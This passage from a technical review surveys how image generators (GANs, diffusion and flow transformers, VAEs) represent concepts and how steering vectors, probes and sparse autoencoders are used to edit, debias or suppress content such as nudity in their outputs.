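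GAN Dissection contains hints of polysemantic channels in a generator, such as the living-room channel that responded to both sofas and ceilings. Some of the channels that people did not agree on a word for may also be polysemantic, while others may represent one thing that is hard to name.

StyleSpace is the best reply to this objection. Wu and colleagues changed style channels one at a time, and each one they examined seemed to control a single attribute, even when several channels acted on the same region. Changing a single entry of w, which feeds into many style channels, usually altered several attributes at once.

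The evidence from single-channel edits covers only part of the generator. Most style channels failed the test for a local effect, and for some facial attributes the search by example found no single channel that controls them. Wu and colleagues display channels from the top of a ranking, so the effects of these channels are probably cleaner than average.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) grouped a face generator's filters, each of which produces one channel, by their contribution to particular image features, and then removed whole groups. Removing a group for brown hair produced blond people, and removing one for blond hair produced brunettes. Because the swap works in both directions, neither colour is simply the default when the channels for hair colour are off.

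Removing the clusters for both teeth and eyes left a face with a closed-lip smile and a strange dark shape where the eyes should be. The paper credits adversarial training for the generator's ability to make up for the missing teeth. A simpler explanation may be enough: many photographed faces have closed lips, so the generator already has a way to draw a mouth without teeth, but it has no such alternative for eyes. The paper shows example images but doesn't report how often the replacement looks natural.

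*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) studies a still larger unit, the connections between components of a conditional GAN. It maps these connections by following gradients through the network, and uses the map during training to correct biases.

Whether it is better to edit single channels or a direction across many channels seems to depend on what one wants to control. Single channels work well for many fine attributes in StyleGAN2, such as the presence of an earring. In Progressive GAN, 65 channels match sofas, which suggests that whole objects involve many channels and that a direction suits them better. The linear reader's success does not show which is better, because its weights for a class could be concentrated on a few channels or spread over hundreds. It would be more informative to compare edits along the direction given by those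 weights with equally strong edits to only its few largest entries.

### What generators share with each other and with classifiers

Some content is represented in very different generators. Oldfield and colleagues found a "background" appearance in all five of theirs (Progressive GAN, BigGAN and three versions of StyleGAN). When they added each generator's vector for this appearance where an object stood, the object disappeared and a background that suited the image took its place.

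This is an intervention, but the evidence is a set of example pictures. The vectors also can't be swapped between generators, because each generator has its own channels. Oldfield and colleagues call it surprising that a background vector appears in such different architectures. It may be less surprising given their method, which starts from the directions in which activation vectors are largest on average. Background fills much of most photographs, so this search is likely to find a background vector in any generator that separates background from objects.

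Categories within a single generator can also share directions. In BigGAN, Härkönen and colleagues found that the sixth principal component zoomed in or out for every category they tested. The effects of later components varied more between categories. One direction that made images bluer looked like winter in some categories and night in others.

#### Joining a classifier to a generator

The linear conversion that let Herdt and colleagues pass activations from the classifier ResNet50 into StyleGAN2 also shows how similar the two networks' representations are. They kept both networks fixed and applied the same conversion at every position, so it could not rearrange the picture. They repeated the experiment with a tissue generator and a ResNet34 trained to segment diseases. They scored each reconstruction by passing it and the original image through another network, then averaging the cosine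 similarity between the two images' activation vectors over all positions.

| Classifier stage | Animals, copied directly | Animals, after conversion | Tissue, after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 4 | – | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The two networks were trained separately, so the success of a linear conversion between them suggests that they encode much of the same information. The third stage provides the strongest evidence, because the first still holds much of the photograph's low-level detail. A control with an untrained classifier would help show how much of the match depends on what the classifier learned.

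At the fourth stage, the transfer reduced the animals to a pattern of fur with no face, though the fur still matched the species, such as tiger or leopard. Tissue was preserved better, perhaps because it is largely repeating texture.

The match is also incomplete at earlier stages. Reconstructions from the third stage lost some of the lighting and colour, and StyleGAN2 filled in a new fur pattern. A generator has to place each spot on a leopard, while a classifier can discard the spots' positions. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this difference by building a classifier of visual concepts on StyleGAN's latent codes instead of a classifier's features, on the grounds that a generator retains rare and subtle details that classifiers often lose.

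BigGAN was harder to join. For the third stage, the layer at the matching depth produced blue images with a similarity of 0.32 on the animal photographs. Using a layer one step nearer the output raised the similarity to 0.72. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the deeper layers rely on BigGAN's category input, which their method does not use.

*Activation vectors for seeing and controlling structure in GAN images* also concludes that StyleGAN2's layers near the output are general, while those further from it specialise in the training images. The evidence comes from testing a StyleGAN2 trained only on wild animals on ImageNet photographs. StyleGAN2 beat BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, for the first two stages. For the third, StyleGAN2 scored 0.58 and BigGAN 0.68, each at its better layer. However, the conversion had also been trained only on animals. When it was trained on ImageNet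 instead, StyleGAN2 scored 0.67, so most of the apparent specialisation may lie in the conversion rather than the generator.

### Combinations missing from the training images

The objects that a generator's channels match reflect its training images. GAN Dissection found that kitchen generators had channels for stoves and cabinets, and that a conference-room generator had separate channels for people's heads and bodies. In a bedroom generator, the number of channels that matched objects rose as training proceeded. These findings are correlations, but they show that the matches develop during training.

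The training images also seem to determine which properties change together. Härkönen and colleagues found that rotating a dog often opened its mouth, and that pushing faces towards "male" tended to put a microphone in front of them. They suggest that the first effect comes from portraits of dogs in the training images.

Some edits had little or no effect on certain faces, and Härkönen and colleagues call these pairings disallowed combinations. Their edit for wrinkles made adults look older but had no significant effect on children. Edits for make-up and lipstick worked on female-looking faces but had little or no effect on male-looking ones. When they combined edits for masculinity and age, every combination worked except a masculine child.

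The evidence again consists of pictures, and it is hard to conclude from a failed edit that the generator cannot produce a combination. Another direction, or a stronger push along the same one, might still produce lipstick on a man. Human raters would be better than classifiers for counting how often these edits fail, because classifiers can share the generator's gender associations.

The failed edits resemble the door that failed to appear in the sky, because in both cases the same change has an effect in one context and none in another. Linear readers can still succeed, because a linear calculation can identify what is in the activations even if the same edit doesn't always work. The layers that turn activations into an image are non-linear, so adding the same vector to two faces can change them differently.

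## Using the same steps on diffusion, flow and other generators

A GAN makes an image in one pass, so each hidden layer produces one feature map per image. Diffusion and flow models run their network many times. In a flow model, the network takes the current noisy image z, the time t and the prompt c, and returns a velocity v, the direction in which the image should change. The sampler moves a short way in that direction and runs the network again:

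new z = z + Δt · v(z, t, c)

Here z is a compressed image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Every layer produces new activations at every step. FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image flow models, has 19 blocks that process text and image side by side. At 28 steps, the usual setting for its "dev" version, these blocks produce 19 × 28 = 532 sets of activations for each image. The faster "schnell" version needs only four steps.

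FLUX.1 is a transformer, so tokens take the place of grid positions. An image token is a vector for one patch of the image, and a text token is a vector for a piece of the prompt. As in a transformer GAN, attention can spread an edit to one patch across the whole image in a single layer.

Only z passes from one step to the next. The network recomputes its hidden activations at each step, so an edit at one step influences the next only through the change it made to z, and later steps can partly undo that change. Most GAN operations have a counterpart, but using it requires choosing a step.

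| In a GAN | In a diffusion or flow transformer | Additional choice |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the vector at one position | Copy the vector of one image token | the step to copy from |
| Fill or paint an area with a vector | Overwrite the image tokens of that area | the step to copy from and the steps to overwrite |
| Add a scaled vector | Add it to image tokens or text tokens | the steps, and the kind of token |
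| Change the latent code | Change the starting noise or the prompt | none |

### The standard recipe

Most current work uses the method in the third row of the table, which replaces h with h + αs. The steering vector s is usually still the difference between the average activations of two groups, but researchers compute one for each chosen layer and step. They get the two groups from pairs of prompts with and without the concept, or by generating many images from one neutral prompt and sorting them with a classifier. Some researchers instead train a linear probe to tell the groups apart and use its weights as s. Researchers usually scale s to length 1 so that α alone sets the strength.

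*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) uses the difference of averages to suppress concepts in FLUX.1. For nudity, it uses 135 pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity", with the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair. It then subtracts the resulting vectors from the text tokens after each of the 19 blocks. The steering strength depends on how closely the prompt matches the concept, so unrelated prompts receive little or no steering.

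On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the vectors reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in schnell's images from 612 to 105. The best of five earlier methods left 342. The FID on 5,000 ordinary captions rose only from 31.63 to 31.91. Vectors from schnell also worked on dev, where they reduced detections from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for dev's own vectors.

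The steering location within a transformer block matters because the block adds an update to its input. Suppose a block receives 2 and adds 3 for one prompt, and receives 4 and adds 7 for the other, so the outputs are 5 and 11. Changing only the first prompt's update from 3 to 7 gives 2 + 7 = 9, short of 11, while shifting its output by the difference of 6 gives 11. At the strongest setting compared for each, steering the block's output left 85 detections with an FID of 32.3, and steering the output of its attention layer left 97 with an FID of 34.5.

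#### Switching one concept for another

Replacing a concept is harder than removing it. A common method reflects the activation vector h across the plane perpendicular to s, which turns horses into motorcycles but also motorcycles into horses. For example, if (3, 0) represents a horse and (0, 3) a motorcycle, then s = (1, −1)/√2. The reflection h − 2(h · s)s swaps the two entries of any vector h, so it also swaps the two concepts.

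Gaintseva and colleagues derive a one-way alternative. Among all maps of the form Ah + b that give the source concept the statistical footprint of the target concept, they choose the one that changes the activations least on average. If the activations have mean zero and their entries are uncorrelated with equal variance, the solution reduces to

new h = h + (c₂ − c₁)(c₁ · h) / (c₁ · c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are the directions of the source and target concepts. With c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), the horse (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), while the motorcycle (0, 3) stays as it is.

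They tested this on the diffusion model SDXL by editing its cross-attention layers, which bring information from the prompt into the image. A CLIP score measures how well an image matches a word.

| Prompts | Measure | Unsteered | Reflection | One-way map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | match with "motorcycle" | 49.1 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Motorcycle | match with "motorcycle" | 70.7 | 52.9 | 70.7 |
| Cow | FID from unsteered images | – | 42.7 | 23.9 |

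The one-way map sometimes changes images more than the simpler method does. At the highest strength in the main comparison, switching violence to peace with the map lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, compared with 20.8 for the simpler method. But the FID between steered and unsteered images was also higher with the map, at 134.6 against 122.2.

#### Choices the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" does not specify the person's gender or age, so the model determines them. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where this happens. They generated images from such prompts, labelled them with a classifier, and trained a probe at every layer and step to predict the label from the average activation vector. They then used the weights of the most accurate probes as steering vectors.

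In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best layers were self-attention layers, in which parts of the image exchange information. Zaleska and colleagues then steered each batch in a randomly chosen direction to even out the results. They measured the remaining bias as the distance from an even distribution. For two genders, a 90 to 10 split gives a distance of √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57.

| | Gender | Age | Race |
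|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steered after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steered after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

Steering more layers can succeed more often but also change the images more. Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 SDXL images of "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded for 91 per cent of the images, with a similarity to the originals of 0.779. Steering the 20 layers with the best probes succeeded for 83 per cent, with a similarity of 0.893, while steering 20 random layers succeeded for only 51 per cent.

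The best step at which to steer depends on where the information comes from. Zaleska and colleagues begin at timestep 15, because their probes can't reliably predict the outcome before then. In *SHIFT* the concept comes from the prompt, and the first steps matter most. When Konovalova and colleagues suppressed the cartoon dog Snoopy in images generated in four steps, steering only the first two lowered the match with "Snoopy" from 28.0 to 18.8, nearly the same as the 18.7 from steering all four. Steering only the last two gave 26.5, no better than a separate edit to the prompt's summary vector alone.

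### Can a constant vector preserve the layout?

The concept and the layout both form in the early steps, so an edit that removes an object can easily rearrange the rest of the picture. *SHIFT* measures this for glasses, hats and smiles. As the strength of the edit tripled, the share of images that still contained the target fell from 79.5 to 49.1 per cent, while LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, rose from 0.273 to 0.535 outside the target region. The method edits only text tokens, so it cannot directly confine a change to one part of the image.

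In *Steering Fields* (September 2026), Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues traced the problem to the use of a constant vector. A sample moves from noise to coarse structure and then to fine detail, and they argue that a direction that suits one stage may not suit another. A constant vector is most likely to go wrong early, when the noisy image looks least like the finished images the vector came from, and an error at that stage damages the composition.

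Their remedy is to compute a new direction at every step. They run the model three times on the same noisy image: with the user's prompt, with a target concept such as "clothed", and with an unwanted one such as "nude". The steered velocity v is the one that minimises

‖v − v_user‖² + μ‖v − v_target‖² − λ‖v − v_unwanted‖²

The first term keeps the result close to the user's prompt, the second pulls it towards the target, and the third pushes it away from the unwanted concept. For FLUX.1 they set μ and λ to 0.3, and the solution then simplifies to

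v = v_user + 0.3 (v_target − v_unwanted)

This resembles ordinary steering, except that the difference in brackets depends on the current image and step. The method changes the velocity rather than the hidden activations, so it works on any flow model and doesn't require choosing a layer. It requires three runs of the network per step instead of one.

*SHIFT* reduced the detection rate for nudity in FLUX.1 images from 70.7 to 37.3 per cent on 79 unsafe prompts. The best constant vector tested reduced it to 41.8 per cent and changed images from ordinary prompts more, with an FID of 40.6 against 34.2. This comparison probably understates what constant vectors can do. The rate was still falling steeply at the highest strength reported, from 48.3 to 41.8 per cent in the last increase, and the vectors tested came from single layers, whereas *SHIFT* steers 19 blocks at once.

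The evidence that the new method protects composition consists mainly of example pictures, so it is weaker than the evidence that the method suppresses nudity. A test on editing existing images provides evidence against this protection. Facchiano and colleagues measured how similar the edited image was to the original, and their method scored 0.809, compared with 0.865 for FlowEdit, another method for flow models, and 0.919 for StableFlow. Their edits followed the new prompt more closely than those of either other method, so part of the lower similarity comes from making more of the requested change.

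#### Where constant vectors are enough

In *SHIFT*, one vector from the first step worked as well as a separate vector for each step. This is compatible with the argument for changing directions, because the directions did drift apart over the four steps. The drift did no harm because the text tokens had lost most of their influence by then. According to an analysis that Konovalova and colleagues cite, the tokens' share of the influence on the result fell from 89.9 per cent at the first step to 5.4 per cent at the last.

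Stronger evidence comes from *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, November 2026). Developers often continue training an image model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for legible text, correct composition or images that people prefer. Meral, Oktay and colleagues tested how much of this improvement a set of constant vectors could reproduce. They froze the original model and, at each block, added the same vector to every token for every prompt. They used different vectors for the early and late halves of the steps, although a single set for all steps did almost as well.

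They fitted the vectors s by minimising the average difference between two velocities:

E‖v_original+s − v_trained‖²

Although fitted without rewards, the vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 per cent of the gain in six image models. The table shows three of these models, all based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and compares the fitted vectors with the simple difference between the two models' average activations.

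| What the reward measures | Difference of averages | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Composition (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |

For composition, then, how the vector was found mattered far more than whether it stayed constant. An average shows how the activations changed, but a large change in activations may have little effect on the image. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of their fitted vectors for legible text that pointed along the average change, the remainder kept 96 per cent of the gain. So if the standard recipe, a difference of averages, fails, a better constant vector may still exist.

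A constant vector can have different effects on different prompts because attention combines it with the rest of the image. Suppose an image token draws a share m of its attention from the text tokens, and steering shifts all their keys, the vectors that determine how much attention they get, by δ. If q is the image token's query, the vector it compares with the keys, and d is their length, the new share m′ satisfies

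m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q · δ/√d)

For a token with m = 0.2, the ratio on the right is 0.25. If its query aligns with δ enough to make the exponential equal 4, the new ratio is 1 and the share rises to 0.5. If its query is perpendicular to δ, the share stays at 0.2.

Meral and colleagues confirmed that this route matters by making image tokens attend to the text keys and values of the unsteered model. The vectors then kept only 20.5 per cent of their gain on legible text, and the fully trained model kept only 26.4 per cent of its gain under the same intervention.

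Constant vectors worked less well when training had taught the model something new. For six invented people, they recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in likeness.

#### Better composition is not control of position

A better composition score means that the model follows its prompts more faithfully. The prompt still specifies what should appear, and the frozen network determines the arrangement. Finding a constant vector that itself moves an object to the left is a different problem, and evidence from another kind of generator suggests that it is hard.

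Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that generate images as sequences of tokens, using the same weights they use for text. They computed each steering vector as a difference of averages from 100 pairs of sentences or 100 pairs of images, and added it to every token the model generated. Vectors from sentences such as "a person is happy" also made images happier. In the model UniAR, the effect of text vectors on images was on average 84 per cent as large as that of image vectors.

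Of the eight concepts, only left and right failed in most settings. Zeng and colleagues' method may be the reason. It averages each image's activations over all its tokens, which discards most of the information about where things are, and then makes the same change at every position. Painting avoids both problems because the user chooses the positions and the vector supplies only the content. Goodfire's painting tool shows that this is feasible in a diffusion model, though a painted vector's effect still has to last through the later steps.

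### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far need someone to name a concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the activations alone. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic form. An activation vector x passes through a wide hidden layer and back:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

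x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each activation vector is therefore approximately a sum of a few columns of W₂, and each column can serve as a steering vector. If a network stores more features than it has channels, this method can separate them. Olson and colleagues applied it to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion and used the resulting features to steer its images.

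DiffLens places a sparse autoencoder at the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5's image network. In the comparison by Zaleska and colleagues, it reduced gender bias from 0.564 to 0.046, while their own probes reached 0.087. It did worse than the probes on race, with a bias of 0.401 compared with 0.266. Directions learned without labels can therefore match or beat those learned with labels, but not for every attribute.

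The main criticism is that the features often fail to correspond to human concepts. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) write that many features are entangled, noisy or impossible to interpret, and that the penalty on z makes training unstable in large models. They propose fixing the features' meanings in advance. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", gets its own block of ten numbers, which are zero unless the prompt contains that concept. They train these numbers together with the table that turns them into a prompt embedding, the form in which the image model receives the text.

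They trained this on about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, leaving out certain combinations, such as blond hair with blue eyes in some settings. Swapping the brown-hair block with the blond-hair one changed the hair colour in every one of more than 50 images they inspected. El Harzli and colleagues note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes altered other parts of the image. Their method also loses the main advantage of sparse autoencoders, finding concepts that nobody had listed. Because it edits the prompt embedding, it offers no more control over position than rewording the prompt.

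### Variational autoencoders

Herdt and Maass expect their method to also work on variational autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that turns a code into an image. Like a GAN generator, the decoder runs once per image, and a convolutional decoder keeps its activations on a grid. Users can therefore copy a vector, fill a map with it and paint with it without choosing a step.

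Researchers have begun to look inside variational autoencoders for causal circuits, which describe how quantities in the network affect one another, as in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. Herdt and Maass's expectation concerns the narrower question of whether a vector from one position produces the same recognisable structure elsewhere. Repeating their displays on a trained decoder would test it.

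Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 already contain a decoder of this type, which turns the final z into pixels. The method would be convenient to try there, but it would probably control layout poorly, because the denoising steps fix the layout before the decoder runs. Painting in the decoder would be better suited to textures and other fine detail.
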